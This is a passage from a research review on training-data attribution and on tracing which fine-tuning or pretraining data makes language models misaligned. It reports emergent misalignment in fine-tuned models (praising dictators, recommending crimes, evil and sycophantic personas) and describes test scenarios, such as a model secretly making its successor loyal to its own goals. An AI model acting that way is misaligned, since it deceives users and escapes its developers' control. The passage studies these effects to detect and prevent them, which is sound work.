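Leave-one-out retraining, which deletes one example and retrains, is the natural test of the influence function because the function is about one example, but it is much noisier than the LDS. Suppose the effects of N examples add up and vary between examples with standard deviation s. The effects of single deletions then differ by about s, while the total effect varies between random halves of the data with a standard deviation of about s√N/2. For 1,024 examples, that is 16 times as large, but the noise from the seed stays roughly the same. Averaging over R seeds reduces this noise only by a factor of √R, so single deletions would need about 256 times as many seeds to be measured equally well.

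In their 2,550-run experiment, Li and colleagues dealt with this by using only 1,024 training passages and 50 seeds. Within each seed, they also gave the full model and the 50 models that each lacked one passage the same starting weights and data order. Deleting a passage reduced its batch from eight passages to seven and left later batches unchanged. For each of the 487 test passages, they ranked the 50 deletions by measured effect and compared this ranking with the predicted one. The average rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA.

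These figures are close to the same methods' LDS on the full dataset, which is some evidence that the LDS is informative about single deletions. However, the confidence interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, is too narrow. It accounts for the choice of test passages but not the choice of deletions. All the passages share the same 50 deletions and 2,550 runs, and different deletions might have given a rather different average. The true agreement may also be higher than 0.397, since some seed noise remains even after 50 seeds.

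### How seed noise lowers the score

Seed noise affects the LDS as well, and it pushes the score towards zero. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, worked out by how much. Let F(S) again be the average output over all seeds for models trained on subset S. An average over only R seeds equals F(S) plus noise. If F(S) varies between subsets with variance σ_F², and single runs vary around it with variance σ_ε², the averages vary with variance σ_F² + σ_ε²/R. The noise has nothing to do with the predictions, so their covariance with the outputs stays the same. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and one of these has grown. Therefore

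measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), with λ = σ_ε²/σ_F².

Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR10, 0.39 for GPT-2 small on the Wikipedia collection WikiText-2, and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With these values, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would have the following measured correlations.

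| Seeds per subset | CIFAR10 | WikiText-2 | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two language models' results depended less on the seed than the image classifiers' did, probably because the language models started from a fixed pretrained model and the classifiers started from random weights. Training on more subsets does not remove the noise from the seed. On CIFAR10, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. The noise lowers every method's correlation on a given test example by the same factor, so it seldom changes which method comes first, but it makes scores hard to compare between evaluations that use different numbers of seeds.

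The remedy, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, is to estimate the noise and subtract it. This requires at least two seeds per subset.

1. For each subset, compute the average output over its R seeds and the variance between those seeds.
2. Average these variances over all subsets to estimate σ_ε².
3. Compute the variance of the subset averages and subtract σ_ε²/R, which leaves an estimate of σ_F².
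4. Divide the covariance between predictions and averages by the standard deviation of the predictions and by σ_F.

In the CIFAR10 case with two seeds, and in units where σ_F² is 1, the subset averages have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, so a true correlation of 0.5 is measured as 0.30. Subtracting 1.715 from the variance restores it to 1 and the correlation to 0.5.

The correction also makes better use of a fixed number of runs. Without it, researchers have to split their runs between adding seeds, which reduces the bias, and adding subsets, which reduces the random error. Even with the best split, Vary and colleagues' bound on the error shrinks only with the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many. With the correction, the bound shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as many. In their experiments, two seeds per subset reproduced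 the usual five-seed score just as accurately with between a half and a fifth as many runs. Noise lowers the five-seed score too, but researchers may want it to compare with published results.

The formula holds for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the LDS uses rank correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution. The WikiText-2 results don't fit this assumption, but the conversion's average error across 220 combinations of task, method and number of runs was below 0.006.

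Rank correlations computed from few subsets are biased. If the true correlation is 0.5, the expected score is too low by about 0.09 with four subsets and by 0.004 with 100. Averaging over thousands of test examples reduces the random error but not this bias. Vary and colleagues remove it with an old formula that combines two kinds of rank correlation. With this correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score on CIFAR10 as 96 had without it.

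They have also published their retraining results, which include outputs from 12,000 image classifiers (300 random halves of CIFAR10 with 40 seeds each) and 8,000 models for each language task (400 halves with 20 seeds each). Anyone with a new attribution method can compute its LDS on these tasks without retraining a model. Researchers who tune a method on such a collection should hold out some of the subsets for the final test, because otherwise the score no longer measures tracking.

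Another way to deal with seed noise is to hold the seed fixed, as Ilyas and Engstrom do with MAGIC, which differentiates through every step of a particular training run. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) followed Ilyas and Engstrom's set-up with 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC scored 0.983, SOURCE (which approximates the same calculation from a few saved copies of the model) 0.387, and EK-FAC 0.257. MAGIC predicted the same 400 results almost perfectly, so noise cannot explain the other two methods' low scores. Those scores are low because of the methods' approximations, and because EK-FAC uses only the end of the run. However, MAGIC requires the researcher to control the training run and to work backwards through all of it for each output of interest.

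EK-FAC's LDS for GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text was 0.39 in one experiment, 0.26 in another, and 0.46 when Vary and colleagues averaged its scores over ten models. An LDS is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods within the same experiment.

### Examples that duplicate or depend on each other

Step 3 of the LDS adds up the scores of individual examples, which assumes that their effects add up, but they may not. If two documents state the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing, while deleting both removes the fact. Other documents are useful only in combination, such as two that each contain half of an argument.

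*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which the LDS is undefined even though the attribution scores are exactly right. The training data has four groups, and the model outputs 1 (success) if it has trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. One standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, a group's average contribution over all orders in which the groups could be added. By symmetry, each group gets 1/4, so the predicted output for any two groups is 1/2. In fact, four of the six possible pairs succeed and two fail. Because the prediction is the same for every pair, its correlation with the results is undefined, and so is the LDS. Someone who knew the rule would predict all six results correctly.

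Leave-one-out scores do even worse in this example. Deleting any one of the four groups leaves the output at 1, so every score is zero. Their sum predicts that deleting groups 1 and 2 together is harmless, but this makes the model fail.

Heidari and colleagues found the same problem in trained models. They divided the data for a small arithmetic task into eight groups, trained transformers on different combinations of groups, and fitted regression models to predict the results. One flexible regression model's direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the results, but the LDS computed from its Shapley values was only 0.386. A simple additive model scored 0.341 on both measures. The two models therefore had similar LDS values, although the flexible one predicted the results far better.

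The team had designed this task to contain strong interactions, but other settings have weaker ones. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on combinations of ten groups of documents about sport and music, an additive model explained 58% of the variation in new results. Their own model, which allows interactions, explained 67%. MAGIC's score of 0.983 is also evidence of weak interactions. Its predictions are sums of individual scores, so the effects of the examples in that experiment must have been very close to additive.

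That evidence covers only the kinds of subsets the experiments used. Suppose ten documents in a large dataset state the same fact. A random half of the data omits all ten about once in 1,024 draws, so an LDS with 100 subsets has less than a one-in-ten chance of including such a subset. A method could therefore score well and still badly mispredict the effect of deleting every document on a topic. The same problem arises when researchers use influence scores to find the fine-tuning data behind a model's misaligned behaviour, because the harmful examples often resemble one another.

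A more relevant test for such uses is to delete the examples that a method ranks highest. Li and colleagues did this for ten test passages, with three seeds, on the full set of 232,585 training passages. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between at each point. Deleting the 128 passages that LoRIF ranked highest raised perplexity on the test passage by 0.87, and deleting the top quarter raised it by 13.1. Deleting the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2. Deleting either quarter leaves the same number of training steps, so the difference must come from which passages were deleted. The ranking therefore identified the right passages, although the test did not check whether the sum of their scores predicted the size of the change.

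### Checks for models too large to retrain

For models with billions of parameters, even a hundred retraining runs are infeasible, so researchers have looked for substitutes for the LDS. Li and colleagues used one called the tail-patch score for their 7- and 70-billion-parameter models. They took the training examples that a method ranked highest for a test passage, trained the finished model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the passage rose.

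On GPT-2 small, the tail-patch test agreed with retraining for gradient-based methods, but it favors methods that measure gradient similarity. This is because one training step on an example raises the probability of a passage roughly in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the plain dot product reached three quarters of LoGRA's tail-patch score (0.41% against 0.55%), whereas on GPT-2 small it had reached less than a fifth of LoGRA's LDS. The comparison is loose because the models and datasets differ, but it suggests that the tail-patch score fails to detect much of the harm from dropping the Hessian. The test also measures the effect of training on an example once more at the end, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it.

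Another substitute for retraining is to check whether the highest-ranked training examples are relevant to the test prompt. For models too large to retrain, Quirke and colleagues provide a set of artificial facts and measure how often a method retrieves the training text that logically implies a given fact. Li and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how relevant the top-ranked training example was to each of 1,000 test prompts. On the 7-billion-parameter model, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGRA 2.49. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they averaged 2.91 and 2.24.

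Relevance is useful to a person who wants to read the training data behind an answer, but it is weak evidence that an example caused the answer. An ordinary text search could do very well on a test of relevance without looking at the model. If a fact appears in a thousand documents, each of them is relevant, but deleting any one probably changes nothing. An example can also matter without resembling the test passage, for example by teaching the model a format or a style of reasoning.

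Even at this size, a few retraining runs can directly test whether the selected training data affects a model's behavior. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from biology texts. They used MAGIC to find the tokens that contributed most to the model's score on a biosecurity test. Removing the top 10% of tokens and retraining raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%. The comparison takes three training runs, although repeating each with a few more seeds would show how much of the difference is due to noise. It tests only the top of the ranking, which is the part a developer would use to filter data.

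## Finding the fine-tuning examples that cause misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it misbehave on subjects that the examples never mention. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The share of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

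A developer can discard a dataset that is entirely harmful, but when harmful examples are mixed with useful ones, they have to decide which to remove. Influence scores can guide that choice, and the direct test of the scores is to remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain.

### Removing examples from a dataset of bad advice

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this test on three datasets of wrong or unsafe advice, one each on cars, careers and education. Each dataset has 6,000 examples, and they used 5,900 of them for training. Their main model was the open model OLMo 3 7B. They fine-tuned it for one pass through the data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

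To measure misalignment, each tuned model answered 44 questions, ten times each. The questions ranged from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out burning oil. Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, scored the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after fine-tuning on bad career advice.

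To compute influence, Paulo and colleagues used the tuned model's own answers to these questions. They weighted each answer's gradient by the difference between its score and the average score for the same question. This cancels what all the answers share, such as being in English, and leaves what separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then scored the training examples with EK-FAC and, separately, with the cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores the Hessian.

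They trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, combining four initialisations with three data orders. The table shows the results for career advice. The comparison is WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful questions and answers from their text.

| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | About 40% |
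| Least influential (EK-FAC) | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | No significant change |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | About 47% |

With 12 models in each group, random variation in the sampled answers gives these differences a standard error of only about 1 point, although variation between training runs adds to it. The smaller number of training steps does not explain the results either, since they barely changed when Paulo and colleagues repeated some of the remaining examples to make up the missing steps.

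Removing the most influential fifth of the examples leaves most of the misalignment in place because a small part of the data is enough to produce it. Models trained on a random 5% of the examples (295) were slightly more misaligned than models trained on all 5,900. Training on the most influential 5% produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while training on a different 5% produced a rate of only 20%. The effects of the examples therefore do not simply add up, but the influence scores still rank them usefully. When Paulo and colleagues trained a separate model on each tenth of the ranking, misalignment mostly rose with predicted influence. Compared with a random tenth, the rate was about 20 points higher for the top tenth and about 20 points lower for the bottom tenth.

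Training on only the top 1% of examples caused little misalignment in a first test, but those 59 examples last only four training steps, and the learning rate takes ten steps to reach its maximum. When Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to reach the usual number of steps, the top 1% restored most of the misalignment and the bottom 1% restored hardly any.

Some of this difference comes from how well the models learned to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth, just under 80% of answers on the training topic were misaligned, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. The scores may therefore identify examples that teach the narrow behaviour strongly, as well as examples that make it spread.

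What makes an example influential is still unclear. One of the highest-ranked answers told someone returning from a career break to claim to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency, while one of the lowest-ranked recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness, subtlety and potential harm. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by EK-FAC score. Example length and training loss were almost useless as predictors.

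### Recognising bad advice and predicting its effect

WildGuard's poor results on a dataset of only bad advice are not very surprising. It classified every example as harmful, so Paulo and colleagues had to rank the examples by its underlying probabilities, which its developers had not calibrated for grading bad advice. The researchers therefore also tested WildGuard on an even mix of good and bad advice, a task much closer to its purpose.

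WildGuard identified the bad advice in this mix almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.9998, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one 99.98% of the time. EK-FAC's AUC was 0.9171. Yet when Paulo and colleagues removed the top 20% of each ranking and retrained, filtering with EK-FAC produced models they describe as "slightly" less misaligned than filtering with WildGuard did. They give no figure for the difference, so the safe conclusion is that EK-FAC filtered about as well as WildGuard despite being much worse at recognising bad advice.

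The proportions help to explain this. All of the examples that WildGuard removed were bad advice, as were 96% of those that EK-FAC removed. Half of the original data was bad advice, and filtering reduced that share to 37.5% with WildGuard and 38.5% with EK-FAC. Any advantage for EK-FAC must therefore come from which bad examples it removed. Predicting the effect of harmful text, rather than just recognising it, requires ranking the bad examples as well as separating them from the good ones.

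The result depends on removing only a fifth of the data. A developer willing to discard half would probably do better with WildGuard, which could then remove nearly all of the bad advice. WildGuard also needs only the text, whereas EK-FAC needs a model that has already become misaligned and that model's answers to test questions, although Paulo and colleagues found that using only half of their questions gave equally good rankings.

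Gradient similarity filtered almost as well as EK-FAC. In the experiments on GPT-2 small, by contrast, dropping the Hessian removed most of the linear datamodeling score. Filtering may work with less precise scores because the right examples only have to fall in the right fifth of the ranking.

### Using one model's scores to filter another's data

If influence scores transferred between models, a developer could compute them on a small model and use them to filter the data for a large one. Paulo and colleagues tested this with ten more models, from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. All of them became misaligned on the same data, but their influence scores ranked the examples differently. On car advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds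 had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so randomness in training explains only part of the difference between models.

Retraining confirmed that the scores partly transfer between models. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's data with another model's scores, the gap between removing the most and the least influential examples was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. They found the same pattern when retraining Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Scores did not clearly transfer better between models from the same family. For example, when they retrained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, scores from the 14-billion-parameter version produced only half the gap that the smaller model's own scores did.

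A dataset's effect can also depend on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with LoRA and by updating all the weights. Averaged over four seeds, 3.4% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned with LoRA and 0.3% with full fine-tuning, though one LoRA seed produced only 0.12%. When they trained on bad medical advice instead, both methods produced rates above 20%. An influence score computed under LoRA may therefore be a poor predictor of effects under full fine-tuning.

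### Persona vectors and Concept Influence

Activations offer a cheaper way to screen training data, in some cases before any fine-tuning. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as evil or sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Researchers find it by averaging the activations over answers that show the trait and subtracting the average over answers that do not. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises the evidence from *Persona Vectors*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method. The further fine-tuning had moved a model along the vector, the more strongly the model showed the trait. The paper also proposed a way to flag suspicious data in advance, by scoring each training example as

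v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here v is the persona vector, x is a question, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the model's own answer before fine-tuning, and a gives the model's activations on a question and answer. The score is called the projection difference. Suppose the training answer measures 5 along the "evil" direction. If the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 4, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. If the model's own answer also measures 5, the score is 0, because the training answer shows no more of the trait than the model's own answer does. A simpler version, the vector filter, leaves out the model's own answer and would give a score of 5 in both cases.

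In *Concept Influence* (2026), Kowal, Paulo and colleagues connect these scores to influence functions. Concept Influence keeps the influence formula but replaces the loss on the test answer with the activation along v:

I_v(z) = g_vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where g_v is the gradient of that activation on a test answer, and g_z and H are the training example's gradient and the Hessian, as before. The aim is to find data that strengthens the trait itself rather than data that shares words with the test answer. Kowal and colleagues show that the projection difference is a rough approximation to this formula. To get there, they drop the Hessian, ignore how the weights link the activations on different inputs, and replace a gradient with a difference in activations. Each step could lose accuracy, so the cheaper scores need their own test by retraining.

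| Score | What it requires | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | Persona vector, activations on the training answers | 57 seconds |
| Projection difference | The same, plus the model's own answers | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | Fine-tuned model, test answers, gradients, Hessian | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | The same, plus a persona vector | 1,170 seconds |

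The times for the last two exclude the work of approximating and inverting the Hessian, so the real difference in cost is larger.

Kowal and colleagues ran the retraining test on four datasets. Half of the examples in each were harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school maths problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, removed different fractions of the data according to each score, and had a language model rate the retrained models for evil and sycophancy. On Qwen, filtering with Concept Influence changed the evil rating more predictably than filtering with ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. On the maths mistakes, which don't look evil even if training on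 them can make a model behave worse, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

The ranking of methods also changed with the trait. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best score on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that it did best because the original model was already somewhat sycophantic, which made it especially useful to compare each training answer with the model's own.

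The vector filter also did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2 base model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil rating of 0.8. All the evil ratings are very low, so the experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions from a little data than that the filter prevents serious misalignment.

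### When activations move but behaviour does not

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a case in which an activation score correctly predicted the change in activations but not the change in behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of directions called features. In four open models, they identified features that led to misaligned answers when artificially strengthened. They then searched a million web pages for the text that activated these features most, and found many stories about villains and domination.

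Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 pages for a feature strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases. But when Vetter and colleagues turned such pages into questions and answers while keeping the human-written content, fine-tuning on them did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When a language model wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages, misalignment reached 10.4% with few incoherent answers. In the same model, new text inspired by random pages produced a rate of only 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed to misalignment, but so did the form or wording of the examples, which the activation score did not reflect. All of these results come from a single training seed.

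### Removing a persona direction during training

Suppressing a persona direction during training might also prevent misalignment. Removing the direction from a finished model tests whether it matters and takes less compute than retraining. Drake and Eberstadt did this with a Qwen2.5-32B model that they had fully fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%, while removing a random direction had no such effect.

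Suppressing the persona direction during training had the opposite effect. Drake and Eberstadt trained on the same kind of data while subtracting a multiple of the direction from the model's activations. The table gives averages over three seeds, with standard deviations where they reported them.

| Model | No steering (%) | Steering away from the persona (%) | Steering along a random direction (%) |
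|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 ± 2.5 | 49.7 ± 1.6 | 15.5–19.4 (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2 ± 2.6 | 28.4 ± 3.1 | 12.0 ± 5.2 |

Nadaf describes this reversal as a result from one seed on the 7-billion-parameter model, which was accurate when he wrote. The later version of Drake and Eberstadt's paper has three seeds at each of the two model sizes, and misalignment rose in all six runs. The finding is still limited to one family of models and one harmful dataset.

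Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. If bad medical advice pushes the model towards the persona and the steering pushes it back, the optimiser can reduce the loss by changing the weights to push harder towards the persona. That extra push would remain in the weights after the steering stops. This is only their interpretation, but it would explain why steering along a random direction did not raise misalignment.

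Projection leaves less room for this kind of compensation because it removes whatever component the activations have along the chosen directions, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Nadaf applied it throughout the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, using four directions extracted from the original model. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0% over three seeds, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. Applying the same projection to a model that had already been fine-tuned removed only about a third of the misalignment. Testing on the finished model suggested the wrong sign for steering, but for projection it gave the right sign and badly understated the size of the effect.

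Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. It may therefore have kept the model from adopting any bad character, including the narrow one the data taught, so it is hard to tell whether the directions are specific to the spread of misalignment.

### Forecasting misalignment from the text

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, predict the effect of a whole dataset without using gradients or activations. Their method therefore also works for proprietary models. It combines four numbers:

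- how often fine-tuning has produced the failure in question, such as deception, in earlier experiments;
- how consistently the dataset pushes towards that failure, as judged by a language model that reads a sample of it;
- the dataset's strongest push towards any failure, from the same readings;
- how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answer to 200 multiple-choice questions.

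A logistic regression turns these into a probability that fine-tuning will increase the failure by more than harmless data would. Each forecast needs only some reading by a language model and a test of the original model. Fitting the regression required results from many fine-tuned models, but later forecasts can reuse the fitted regression without more retraining.

Chen and colleagues tested the forecasts on 426 combinations of model, dataset and failure. The datasets were new, and the models were the five strongest of their 17, which they had not used to fit the regression. The forecasts had an AUC of 0.801, compared with 0.653 for the best language model asked to forecast directly. The mean squared error of the probabilities was 0.134. Misalignment increased in about 22% of the cases, so giving every case a probability of 22% would have produced an error of about 0.17. The forecasts were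 clearly better than that, but many were still wrong.

There is weaker evidence that the forecasts help choose which examples to remove. Chen and colleagues used them to help a classifier filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a standard fine-tuning dataset, and then trained four models on the remaining conversations. On the multiple-choice test, this filtering added the least misalignment in all four models, with one tie. Deleting half of the data at random was the worst option for three of the models, so how well a filter appears to work depends on the control. When forecast-based filtering was compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples, the results were mixed. In longer simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, fine-tuning raised the misalignment score by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, a difference within the margin of error.

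## Pretraining language models with and without text about AI

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it with many versions of a dataset. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of mostly web text, which takes far more compute. Yet some claims about alignment concern pretraining data. One is the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. Web text contains many stories and warnings about dangerous AI, and a language model told that it is an AI may behave like the AIs this text describes.

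Nearly all existing language models have trained on text about AI, so they can't be used to test its effect directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models pretrained with different amounts of it in *Alignment Pretraining*.

### Four versions of the training data

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text. A midtraining stage followed, with 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality text, including a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to teach the format of the later test. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000. The four conditions were:

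- unfiltered text;
- filtered text, without documents that a keyword list flagged as being about AI or about other non-human intelligences behaving badly;
- unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI chooses a misaligned action;
- unfiltered text plus artificial documents in which an AI chooses an aligned action.

The artificial documents made up about 1% of the training data in the last two conditions.

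The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. Other language models then wrote the artificial documents, about 2,800 of each kind for every question based on an article or podcast and none for the textbook questions.

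All four models then went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. They trained on 2.15 million example conversations, then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The "HHH prompt" is an instruction to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Training data | Articles, before post-training (%) | Articles, after (%) | Articles, after, HHH prompt (%) | Textbook, before (%) | Textbook, after (%) |
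|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 30.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 | 40.1 | 19.0 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 | 5.9 | 9.6 |

Adding text about aligned AI lowered the rate on article questions from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced this difference from 36 points to 22, but the model with the added text remained the most aligned. Filtering had a smaller effect, which shrank from 14 points to 4.

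The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by 6 points before post-training, as the hypothesis predicts, but after post-training the same model scored 8 points below the unfiltered one. Testing only the pretrained model would therefore have given the wrong sign for the effect on the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned about a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, but they did not test this.

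### What the comparison leaves open

Each condition had only one training run. The standard errors that Tice and colleagues report, mostly 1 to 2 points, measure variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across pretraining seeds. The 36-point fall would be only two standard deviations from zero if the standard deviation between seeds were about 13 points, which seems very unlikely. The same would be true of the 6-point rise if it were only about 2 points. The main result is therefore probably not due to chance, but the smaller differences could be.

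The filter also removed text that wasn't about AI. Tice and colleagues designed the keyword list to miss as little text about AI as possible, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. One removed document was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on professional networking but also mentioned conflict between intelligent species. The researchers replaced the removed text by repeating about 46 billion tokens of documents they had kept. A control that removed and replaced the same amount of other text on science, software and military subjects would help show how much of the effect came from text about AI.

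Part of the gap may also come from the test format. Every question appears with its answers in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position, which may have pulled its score towards 50%.

The questions about aligned and misaligned behaviour closely resemble the added documents, which language models wrote to match the article questions. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. But this is only a partial check, because one language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dilemmas.

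The evidence is weaker where the training documents and the test are less alike. Midtraining on fiction with kind and reliable AI characters helped much less, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the main reason their other documents worked so well. Training on the documents about aligned AI barely changed the model's scores for the five standard personality traits, such as agreeableness, on a questionnaire, although it lowered some scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy before post-training. It also did not protect the model against emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

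### Adding the documents later in training

Tice and colleagues also tested two shortcuts that take less compute. The first started from the unfiltered model at the end of pretraining and added 500 million tokens of artificial documents during midtraining, so only the last 9% of training had to be repeated. The second started after midtraining and continued training for another billion tokens, half of them from the same documents, which added only about 0.2% to the number of training tokens.

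Dividing the effect of each shortcut by the effect of full pretraining gives the share it recovers:

share = (unfiltered − shortcut) / (unfiltered − full pretraining).

After post-training, for example, the rates on article questions were 34.9% for the unfiltered model, 24.2% with documents about aligned AI in midtraining only, and 13.2% with the documents throughout. Adding the documents only in midtraining therefore achieved 10.7 points of the 21.7-point reduction, or 49%. The table gives the same calculation for the other results.

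| Test | Midtraining only | Continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, before post-training | 109% | 123% |
| Textbook, before post-training | 105% | 116% |
| Articles, after post-training | 49% | 91% |
| Textbook, after post-training | 39% | 85% |
| Articles, after, HHH prompt | 81% | 100% |
| Textbook, after, HHH prompt | 74% | 93% |

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) used continued pretraining on an 8-billion-parameter model. It notes that this method could exaggerate an effect, because the model learns the new documents last, or understate what full pretraining would achieve. In the experiments with text about AI, the shortcuts overstated the effect before post-training and mostly understated it afterwards.

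These shares are imprecise because each comes from three single runs. When the comparison instead uses models trained on filtered text, the shares on article questions after post-training are 68% for midtraining and 124% for continued pretraining. Still, both shortcuts correctly predicted that documents about aligned AI would make the finished assistant choose fewer misaligned actions.

For documents about misaligned AI, the shortcuts predicted the wrong direction. After post-training, the unfiltered model's misalignment rate on article questions was 35%. The rate was 45% with the documents in midtraining and 46% with continued pretraining, but 27% with the documents throughout pretraining. Someone relying on a shortcut would have concluded that such text makes the finished assistant worse. The full-pretraining result needs repeating, though, because that model's misalignment rate fell sharply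 early in midtraining, while it was still training on the same share of misaligned documents, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

A shortcut that starts from an existing model can't replace the filtered run, because that model has already trained on the text the experiment is meant to leave out.

The best time to add safety data also depends on how researchers test the model. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, introducing refusals and rewritten versions of harmful web pages at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. The later starts produced the safest pretrained models under ordinary text generation, but starting at the beginning was best when a search method discarded continuations likely to be harmful. A later start also meant less safety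 data in total, so the experiment does not isolate timing. Still, the results make it unlikely that one correction factor could convert the effect of late training into the effect of full pretraining.

### Smaller models and later fine-tuning

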